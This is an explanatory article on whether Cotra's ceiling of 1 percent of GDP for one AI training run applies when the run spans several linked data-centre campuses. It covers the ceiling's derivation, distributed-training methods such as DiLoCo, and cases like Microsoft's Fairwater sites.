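# Training one AI model across several campuses, and whether spending ceilings for a single run still apply

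## Where does the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP for one training run come from?

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that start out random. During training, software repeatedly shows the network examples, compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses speech recognition as an example. The model receives a recording, predicts the words and is given the correct transcript, and after millions of rounds it transcribes reliably. A *training run* is the computation that produces one model's weights. It occupies expensive chips, often for months.

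Forecasters who estimate how large training runs could become need to estimate how much anyone would pay for one. A well-known assumption is that the limit is about 1 percent of the yearly GDP of the largest economy, currently the United States. Companies have since begun to connect data centre campuses hundreds of kilometres apart, as Microsoft has done with its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and they say the connected sites can work on a single job. Whether the old limit applies to such a run depends on what the limit measures, which goes back to a calculation from 2020.

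Researchers measure a training run by its *compute*, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A run's compute is roughly the number of parameters times the number of pieces of training data, times a small factor. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the factor was about six. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a set of rough calculations about future models, estimates that one dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP at that time. At that price, training GPT-3 would cost roughly $3 million.

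That sum covers only the *final run*, which produces the weights the developer keeps. The developer also pays for earlier, smaller experiments, failed runs, and staff salaries throughout the project. The *all-in project cost* is everything the developer spends to obtain the model, including the final run. It can be many times the cost of the final run alone, and the 1 percent figure depends heavily on the ratio between the two.

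### The question behind the number

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer would be able and willing to pay for enough compute to train a "transformative model" (TAI stands for transformative AI). A guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI defines this as a single model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies of it were running. Cotra estimated a probability distribution for the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, and reduced that requirement over time as algorithms improved. She calculated the compute a buyer could afford each year by multiplying the dollars available for one run by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Her forecast for each year is the probability that the required compute is less than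 the affordable amount.

The ceiling limits spending, which had been growing so fast on the largest runs that extrapolating it soon gave absurd results. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the growth in compute and found that one cutting-edge model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date moved only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. June 2026 has passed without such a run. Anyone who projects spending over decades has to decide where the growth stops, and Cotra, whose forecast extends to 2100, chose a share of GDP.

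### From megaprojects to 1 percent

To set the size of that share, she looked to two US government projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo about $98 billion over fourteen. The ceiling depends on their share of GDP at the time, for which Hadshar quotes Cotra's figures in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The Manhattan Project took about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, or an average of 0.34 percent a year. Apollo took about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years, or an average of 0.9 percent a year.

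Cotra concluded from these precedents that a government could spend around 0.75 percent of GDP a year for about four years. The total is 3 percent of one year's GDP, which is between the two historical cases and nearer to Apollo. She then raised the estimate to 1 percent of GDP a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total, because transformative AI would probably be worth more, economically and strategically, than either the bomb or the Moon landing.

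The project has to pay for more than the final run, so Cotra divided by an assumed ratio of 5 between all-in project cost and the cost of the final run. The whole derivation fits on three lines:

- precedent: 0.75 percent × 4 years = 3 percent of one year's GDP
- adjusted for the value of the prize: 1 percent × 5 years = 5 percent
- final run alone: 5 percent ÷ 5 = 1 percent

With US GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, the whole project would cost $1.05 trillion and its final run $210 billion. The upward adjustment to 5 percent is fairly large and rests on judgement. That figure is about three times what the Manhattan Project took and 40 percent more than Apollo took in its peak years. Without the adjustment, the same division would give a ceiling of 0.6 percent.

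The ratio of all-in costs to the cost of the final run is even less certain. Cotra thought it was between 10 and 100 in 2020. She expected it to fall to between 2 and 10, since a developer about to spend billions on one run has a strong reason to economise on everything around it. A ratio of 5 gives the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, but a ratio of 2 would give 2.5 percent, or $525 billion at 2020 GDP, and a ratio of 10 would give 0.5 percent, or $105 billion. Cotra wrote that she "assumed" the maximum, and it seems best to read the 1 percent as a round number in the middle of a fivefold range.

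The ceiling also depends on a less obvious assumption, that five years of budget go toward one final run. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* starts from the same two megaprojects and scales them to annual budgets of about $60 billion and $140 billion at 2020 GDP, but it assumes a few large runs every year, each costing $10 billion to $100 billion. The top of that range is a little under half of Cotra's $210 billion, although the historical evidence is the same. A government that saved up for one enormous run could spend more on it than a government that trained a new model every few months could spend on each. The precedents don't help us choose between these assumptions, because neither the bomb nor the Moon landing had anything much like a final run.

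### The path up to the ceiling

Cotra also had to make assumptions about how quickly spending would rise. The most expensive published training run she knew of was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. It took a little over 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, in 2020 dollars. Spending would have to double every six months for five years to reach that level, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford.

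Growth had to slow after 2025, and Cotra based her estimate for this period on how much a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. The large technology companies were each worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought one of them might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value, or another $100 billion to $500 billion, for a sufficiently promising project. She concluded that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model, of which about $100 billion might go to compute for the final run. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 requires spending to double roughly every two years.

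The model bases growth in spending on corporate cash and credit, and the ceiling on what the US government once spent on a war and the space race. Cotra did not claim that one company would pay the full 1 percent the way a government might.

The ceiling itself rises, because Cotra let the GDP of the largest economy grow by 3 percent a year, close to the American average of recent decades. If GDP starts from $21 trillion in 2020, the two lines run as follows, in 2020 dollars:

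| Year | Most expensive run, doubling every two years | 1 percent of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $243 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $282 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $327 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $379 billion |
| 2042 | $362 billion | $402 billion |
| 2043 | $512 billion | $414 billion |

Spending on one run reaches the ceiling when 2^(t/2) = 243 × 1.03^t, where t is the number of years after 2025. This gives t ≈ 17.3, or 2042, when one run would cost about $406 billion. The date is uncertain because it depends on how fast spending grows. Doubling exactly every two years gives $181 billion in 2040, but Cotra's figure for that year is $100 billion, and a path through that figure would meet the ceiling at the end of 2044. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, which moves the date to 2047. Cotra's own curve also bends near the ceiling and approaches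 it gradually, whereas the calculation here assumes constant growth rates.

Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GDP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. While spending also doubles every two years, the compute in the largest affordable run grows by about 87 percent a year. At the ceiling, that growth drops to about 36 percent a year, nearly all of it from cheaper hardware. The dollar limit then takes more than 23 years to double. Karnofsky has remarked that AI labs might one day be able to spend "$1 trillion and beyond" on training large models, but the limit does not pass $1 trillion until the early 2070s.

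The ceiling matters only to someone who expects spending to grow quickly. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record in such contests) expected the largest AI experiment of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, and the answers for 2050 implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. On that path, spending would not reach 1 percent of GDP until about 2190. Many of these forecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiple, without asking how much a megaproject could spend. Of the inputs Hadshar could compare, spending growth accounted for the largest share of the difference between the tournament's results and Cotra's.

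Other forecasters have reached a date near Cotra's from a different starting point. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* sets its threshold at $233 billion, 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. If the historical trend continued, the most expensive run would pass that cost in 2032. The study's best guess allows for slower growth, starting from a cost of $380 million in 2025 and reaching the threshold in 2040. Its 90 percent interval runs from 2033 to 2062, a range of almost thirty years that probably reflects how uncertain the date is.

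### A price for compute, wherever the chips are

Cotra capped the price of the compute that a run uses, which is the run's FLOP divided by the FLOP that a dollar buys. She estimated FLOP per dollar from the rental price of a V100, an Nvidia chip, which was about $1 an hour, and assumed that training uses about a third of the chip's theoretical speed. At that price, a developer who rents 10,000 chips for 100 days pays $24 million for 24 million chip-hours. This rent covers only part of what the owner spent on the chips, the building, the transformers and the cooling plant. The owner recovers the rest from later users.

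A company that builds its own campus spends far more at the outset than any one run would cost at rental prices. Cotra's ceiling applies to the cost of one run, so comparing it with a campus's construction budget mixes two different quantities. How much of that budget to charge to one run is a separate accounting question. The mistake is easy to make because people also compare larger totals with megaprojects. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, for instance, describes a national AI project partly by its total investment in compute, which would reach a share of US GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's at their peak. That total could pay for many runs, as well as for the chips that serve users.

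Because the ceiling is in dollars, the amount of compute under it changes with the price of compute. In 2020 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Two years later she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly ten times as much. She gave three reasons: the next Nvidia chip, the A100, delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar; large companies pay a third to a half of the rental price she had used; and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed. The ceiling stayed at 1 percent of GDP, but the largest run possible under it in 2025 rose from about 10²⁹ FLOP to about 10³⁰.

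The ceiling is calculated from GDP, a share of GDP, a number of years, the ratio of all-in cost to the cost of the final run, and the price of a FLOP. Location is not an input, so a run that uses a given number of FLOP at a given price takes up the same share of the ceiling on one campus as on five. Cotra's model also assumes that anyone with the money can get the compute, with no limit on how much electricity a site can draw or how many chips fit on it. Linking campuses may help a developer get past those physical limits, but the 1 percent figure is not an estimate of them.

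Distance can still matter indirectly, by raising the price of computation. A chip costs as much per hour when it waits for data as when it calculates, which is why Cotra had to assume a utilization rate. If chips on separate campuses spend more time waiting for one another, each useful FLOP costs more and the same budget buys a smaller run. For example, a drop in utilization from one half of theoretical speed to one third would raise the price of a run of the same size by 50 percent.

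## How can campuses hundreds of kilometres apart train one model?

Distance makes a training run more expensive only if chips have to wait for data. How long they wait depends on how much data the campuses send each other and how often. The simplest way to split a run across campuses is *data parallelism*, in which every campus holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The campuses then need to communicate only once per weight update.

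### One training step across several sites

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of data, which for a large language model means millions of tokens, and then changes its weights once. Across several sites, one step goes like this:

1. The training software divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a *local gradient*. This is a list with one number per weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error on the site's share of the data.
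3. The sites exchange their local gradients and combine them into an average. This exchange is the *synchronisation*.
4. Every site uses the average to update its weights. All the copies are now identical again, and the next step can begin.

Suppose there are M sites, and site m handles a fraction sₘ of the batch and gets the local gradient gₘ. The combined gradient g and the new weights w are:

- g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_M g_M
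- w_new = w_old − ηg

The learning rate, η, controls the size of the change. Practical optimisers such as AdamW also keep a running record of past gradients, but every site does the same calculation. The gradient for the whole batch equals this weighted average, so a run on five campuses gives the same model as a run on one, apart from rounding, though it may take longer.

The sites still need to add up their gradients. They can do this with a *ring all-reduce*, in which each site communicates only with its two neighbours. This avoids overloading the links of a central site that would otherwise receive every gradient. The software splits the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. For each piece, two partial sums start from neighbouring sites and travel round the ring in opposite directions, and each site on the way adds its own numbers. A site on the far side adds the two sums together,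 and the total travels back to every site. Different pieces start at different sites, which keeps all the links in use. In the version that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes, each link carries (M − 1)/M of the gradient in each direction, where M is the number of sites. This is less than one full gradient however many sites take part.

The whole exchange takes as long as one trip round the ring, plus the time to push the data onto the links:

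- time per synchronisation ≈ 5 microseconds × kilometres of fibre + gradient size in bits ÷ bandwidth

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds about 5 microseconds of delay and a thousand kilometres adds about 5 milliseconds. A developer can do little about this delay except choose closer sites, but can shorten the time needed to transmit the data by laying more fibre.

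### Splitting the model itself

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the software must also split each copy across many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main methods, which differ greatly in how often the chips must communicate.

| Method | What each group of chips handles | When the groups exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a share of the batch | once per update of the weights |
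| Pipeline parallelism | a block of consecutive layers | each time a small portion of the batch passes to the next block, and again on the way back |
| Tensor parallelism | a part of each weight matrix | after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | some of the model's "experts" | within each layer that contains experts |

Distance slows tensor parallelism most. In a model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, one forward pass and one backward pass together require 480 exchanges, one after another. Inside a cluster, where each exchange takes about 9 microseconds, the delays add up to about 4 milliseconds. If every exchange had to cross 1,000 km of fibre, they would add up to 2.4 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. Teaching material from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises keeping tensor parallelism within a single node, the small group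 of chips in one server.

It is less clear whether pipeline parallelism is practical between campuses. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta organises training jobs that use about 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between zones of the same building, and keeps methods that need more communication inside one zone. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic crosses between buildings. Pipeline stages have to exchange data for every small portion of the batch, and chips sit idle whenever the software cannot overlap that exchange with other work.

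Meta's arrangement may not suit every model. Li and colleagues restricted the link between two groups of chips to a sixteenth of the bandwidth the chips could have used. For a dense model with 17 billion parameters, in which every weight helps process every token, data parallelism across the link was 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many separate parts, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. For one with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster. Data parallelism has to send gradients for the weights of all the experts, whereas a pipeline sends only the intermediate results, whose size doesn't depend on the number of experts.

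These tests used 128 chips or fewer, so the exact percentages may not hold for a frontier run. But developers increasingly use mixture-of-experts models, and for those the best method to use between campuses probably depends on the bandwidth.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what network data parallelism would need for a very large run. In the eastern United States, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, 23 gas-fired power plants each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. In its design, data centres next to these plants could draw 10 gigawatts in total, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites.

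After cooling and other overhead, that is enough power for about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. Running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed for 100 days, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI made the calculation.

The hypothetical model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the capacity of the chips.

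The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, and it also means fewer steps and fewer exchanges. Beyond a certain point, called the *critical batch size*, more data per step improves the gradient very little, and the extra computation is largely wasted. Epoch AI puts the critical batch for this run at 1.1 billion tokens. The rest is arithmetic:

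- number of steps: 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million
- time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
- size of the gradient: 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits)
- time to send it at 6 petabits per second: about 190 milliseconds
- propagation delay: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds
- total per exchange: about 220 milliseconds, or just under 5 percent of a step

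The run would therefore take at most 5 days longer than at a single site, even if all the chips stopped during the exchange. In practice, the software calculates gradients from the last layer back to the first, so it can send those of the last layers while still working on the earlier ones.

A link of 6 petabits per second has thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it costs relatively little to build over land. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, or $256 million for the whole ring. The link needs about 120 pairs of fibres, each carrying 51.2 terabits per second, and the fibre and its casing cost about $32 million. Each site also needs about 240 optical switches, at a total cost of $120 million. The whole network comes to roughly $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and more than $150 billion for the racks. These are capital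 costs for buildings and equipment that would be used for far more than one run.

Even if the network cost five times as much, it would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the buildings and racks. Batch size matters much more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With the same limit, this run would need 32 million steps of about 0.27 seconds each, and exchanges of 220 milliseconds could make the run 80 percent longer. Extra bandwidth could not bring the delay back to 5 percent, because 5 percent of such a step is 14 milliseconds and light alone takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring.

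Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion from a study by Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. The extrapolation is long because the hypothetical run uses more than sixty times the 30 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew.

Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved coordination inside each site and that the long links rarely lose data. Its estimate allows for about one retransmission per exchange. That may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues report that Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as the network inside a building. However, the example covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A real developer would use much of the compute for generating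 synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, which are easier to distribute.

Despite the low cost of the network, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power. Every long link adds a possible point of failure, and engineers need more complicated software to schedule the work and save its progress. The developer also has to get permits and find skilled workers in many places. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a future method that needs constant communication might not work across them.

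Limits on electricity supply favour splitting a cluster across several sites. In the United States, requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site, and to link sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

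### Two sites 1,000 km apart

Nvidia has tried data parallelism over a long distance on a much smaller scale. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a data centre in Chicago. They then used 1,536 chips there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Together, the two sites achieved over 96 percent of the single site's throughput, and the chips ran at 49 percent of their theoretical maximum speed instead of 51 percent.

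Much of this efficiency came from a *hierarchical all-reduce*, which limits the data that crosses the long link. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice. Chips that hold the same slice at different sites then exchange their totals, and finally the chips at each site share the finished slices with each other. The software also splits the long-distance traffic into chunks and sends them while the chips are calculating.

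A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, the distance on a map gives an estimate of only 10 milliseconds. The cable probably takes a roundabout route and the equipment probably adds some delay, so estimates based on map distance can be too low.

A 4 percent loss in throughput raises the price of each useful FLOP by about 4 percent, which makes little difference to a spending ceiling. But Epoch AI's design has 1,200 times as many chips as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's result is better evidence about distance than about operating a cluster of that size.

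### Synchronising less often

Without dedicated fibre, exchanging gradients at every training step is far too slow. A model with 12 billion parameters has a 16-bit gradient of 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second. A developer with such a link can instead let each site train alone and combine the results only occasionally.

The idea predates large language models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces it to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted it to language models with DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), an algorithm with two loops.

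In the inner loop, every site starts from the same weights, w_start, and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, with no communication at all. By the end, site m has reached weights wₘ, which differ from those of the other sites. The outer loop then treats the distance each site has moved as if it were a gradient:

- movement of one site: Δₘ = w_start − wₘ
- average movement: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M
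- new shared weights: w_new = OuterOpt(w_start, Δ)

OuterOpt is a second optimiser. If it only subtracted Δ from the starting weights, the result would be the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models with Nesterov momentum, which carries forward part of the previous outer updates. All sites then continue from w_new, and the inner loop starts again.

The sites communicate once every H training steps instead of after every step, so they send H times less data. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Douillard and colleagues were able to raise H to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

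Unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo does not produce the same model as training at a single site would. The copies drift apart during the inner loop, and averaging their changes only approximates training on all the data together. The penalty grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from work by Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A developer would need about 1.5 times as much compute to make up for it, a far larger penalty than the 4 percent in Nvidia's test. By naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site.

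Another weakness of the original method is that each exchange involves the entire model, and all the computers wait for it to finish. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. It used 100 inner steps between exchanges and compressed the exchanged numbers to 8 bits. The computers worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, which wasted about a sixth of their time.

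Streaming DiLoCo (2025) reduces the time spent waiting for synchronisation by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronising them at different times while training continues. Combined with 4-bit compression, this needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

#### Training that continues when chips fail

Under Streaming DiLoCo, every site must still wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A separate program on ordinary processors collects fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for other learners, then combines the fragments and sends back the result. Learners that have processed more data since the last exchange have more influence on the result. If a learner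 breaks down, the others continue, and it can copy the current weights when it returns.

This matters because chips in a large cluster fail constantly. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 3.7 million chips, as in Epoch AI's design, has a failure every 8 or 9 seconds, or about one for every two training steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters with this deliberately harsh failure rate. With 2.4 million chips, a cluster using ordinary data parallelism did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when the software could continue without the broken part after a short interruption. Using sixteen independent learners raised this to 86 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of a 5 percent delay does not account for such failures, although a single campus with as many chips would have them too.

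Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, that the method has also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

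The effect on quality is less clear. In experiments with eight learners, dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters matched the benchmark scores of models trained with ordinary data parallelism. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with data parallelism. These results seem hard to reconcile with a penalty of 1.5 times the compute for eight sites. The newer system merges the learners' results differently, which may have helped, and its developers report that the method compares better with data parallelism as models grow. Averages over a handful of benchmarks may also be too coarse to reveal a moderate loss of compute.

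#### Hiding the remaining waiting time

Over ordinary links, bandwidth is a much greater obstacle than distance, even between continents. Suppose two sites 14,500 km apart train a 32-billion-parameter model over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. At 16 bits per parameter, one full exchange would take about 20 seconds, while light would cover the distance in about 70 milliseconds.

Researchers are still trying to eliminate such waits without harming the model. Sites can keep training during an exchange and apply its result one round late, but by then the result is out of date, and models learn less well from it. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the weights at every site and alternates between them, training one during the exchange for the other. Its models reached lower error than those from earlier methods that overlap training with the exchange, but the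 largest had only half a billion parameters and the experiments used no more than 16 workers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) has sites mix their weights approximately instead of agreeing on them exactly, which keeps the chips busier but can make training less stable.

Nobody has shown that these methods work for a frontier model. The largest example in Epoch AI's review, a model that the Templar network was training in December 2025, has 72 billion parameters, a thousandth of the number in the 10-gigawatt design. Li and colleagues explain that Meta considers only lossless methods for its own cross-building runs, because anything that alters the result would interfere with the work of the teams who tune and debug the model. A company that can afford its own fibre has little reason to risk using an unproven method. DiLoCo and its successors seem most useful to developers who can't afford fibre,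 or who want to use spare chips in scattered places.

### How many chips can work on one run?

Linking campuses gives a developer more chips, but a single run can use only so many efficiently. In a 2024 analysis summarised by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph looked for the point at which moving data takes longer than calculating with it.

To multiply two matrices with d rows and d columns, a chip performs about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of its memory. With large matrices, the arithmetic takes most of the time. To spread the work over more chips, the software has to cut the matrices into smaller pieces, and as d shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the data movement. Eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory and from other chips.

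Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concluded that, with the hardware and methods of 2024, a three-month run can be larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but each useful FLOP becomes more expensive past that size.

Further on there is a limit that money cannot overcome. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, it needs 20N/B steps, so if the run may last a time T, each step can take at most T × B ÷ 20N. A step also has a minimum length. With L layers, two matrix multiplications per layer and a delay of t for each exchange between chips, the forward and backward passes take at least 4 × L × t. Therefore:

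- 4 × L × t ≤ T × B ÷ (20 × N)
- N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × t)

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens with a delay of 9 microseconds between chips in the same cluster, can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall". Adding campuses does not change the limit, because it depends on the delay within a cluster.

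Larger batches move this limit because training takes fewer steps. They also let runs grow larger before efficiency falls, since each chip does more work between exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size would grow with the cube root of model size. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a faster increase, with a critical batch size of 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a training set of D tokens. With this formula, efficiency starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

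The difference affects whether money or engineering limits a run first. One percent of US GDP would buy about 10³⁰ FLOP at the compute price Cotra's later estimate projected for 2025. That is fifty times the lower threshold and a third of the higher one. If the lower threshold is right, efficiency would start to fall long before a developer reached the spending ceiling. Under the higher threshold, the developer would reach the ceiling first.

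Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, already exceeds the lower threshold. It depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, four times the critical batch of about 280 million that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for a run of 2,000 trillion tokens. At the smaller batch size, each step would last only 1.2 seconds, and the same 220-millisecond exchange would lengthen the run by up to 18 percent unless the developer bought more bandwidth or carried out part of the exchange during calculation.

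## Have frontier models been trained across several campuses?

Epoch AI's design and Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn suggest that a run could span distant campuses at little extra cost. It is harder to find out whether companies have trained *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, in this way, because developers seldom publish where they train. News about linked data centres also tends to merge three separate claims:

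1. A company has connected distant sites with fast links.
2. The connected sites can share one training job.
3. The company has trained a particular frontier model across them.

Installed fibre establishes only the first claim, since a company may also use it to copy data or move customers' work between sites. The second claim requires someone to run a job across the link, or at least explain how it would run. The third requires the name of a model and some information about where the chips that trained it were.

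| Case | Connected? | Able to share one job? | Named frontier model trained across them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta | yes | Microsoft says so | no known case |
| Google's sites, first Gemini models | yes | yes | yes, at an unknown distance |
| OpenAI's clusters, GPT-4.5 | yes | yes | yes, but perhaps on one campus |
| Meta's buildings, Llama 4 | yes | yes | yes, but less than 17 km apart |
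| Meta's buildings, Muse Wonder | yes | yes | no, Meta used one campus |

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is a family of Microsoft data centres that share a design for AI. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. The site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, came online in the first half of 2026, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported on 23 June that Microsoft had finished its first data centre there. The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Activates Fairwater AI Superfactory*. Microsoft's feature article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company plans to connect them to others now under construction around the United States.

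Microsoft announced the network soon after its Atlanta site opened, months before it finished the data centre in Wisconsin. Its statements at the time about the two sites working together therefore described a plan more than experience.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, an engineering post by its cloud and AI chief, Scott Guthrie, describes the design's three levels. Up to 72 Nvidia chips share a rack and pool their memory. A second network, with 800 gigabits per second for each chip, joins all the racks on a site into one cluster, which can contain hundreds of thousands of chips. The speed of light limits how closely chips can work together even inside a building, so Microsoft keeps the cables short by stacking the racks on two floors and packing them densely, at about 140 kilowatts per rack.

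The third level is the AI WAN (wide area network), a system of optical fibre that Microsoft reserves for AI traffic. It connects the Fairwater sites to each other, to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers and to the rest of its cloud. Microsoft laid some of the cable for this purpose and reused some that it had bought years earlier. It added 120,000 miles of fibre in about a year. If that figure counts every strand in a cable separately, as is usual in the industry, the cable routes are much shorter than 120,000 miles. A single 144-strand cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta would contain about 100,000 fibre miles.

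#### How much the network can carry

Guthrie told a company conference in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes collecting public statements on the subject, quotes the remark. At that rate, sending the 16-bit gradient of a model with one trillion parameters would take 0.04 seconds, and light would need about another 0.006 seconds to cover 1,100 km. These delays would add little to a training step that lasts several seconds.

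Microsoft wants the connected sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the network looks rather slow for models that large. The gradient of a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 4 seconds to send, almost as long as a whole training step in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which assumed fifteen times as much bandwidth. Microsoft may have expanded the network since Guthrie spoke. But the 400 terabits may be the capacity of the whole network, in which case the route between Wisconsin and Atlanta has less.

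#### One job or a shared pool?

In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager for cloud infrastructure at Microsoft, describes the network's purpose as "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", with multiple sites supporting that job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, describes what sounds like data parallelism across the sites. Microsoft expects jobs that would otherwise take several months to take weeks on the linked sites.

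Guthrie, however, writes in the engineering post that training used to be one monolithic job but now consists of several kinds of work: pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data), reinforcement learning (practising tasks with rewards for success) and generating synthetic data. The AI WAN is meant for "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads", so that Microsoft can send each kind of work to a suitable site and leave fewer chips idle. The feature article contains a similar list, a few paragraphs after Speirs's phrase "one complex job".

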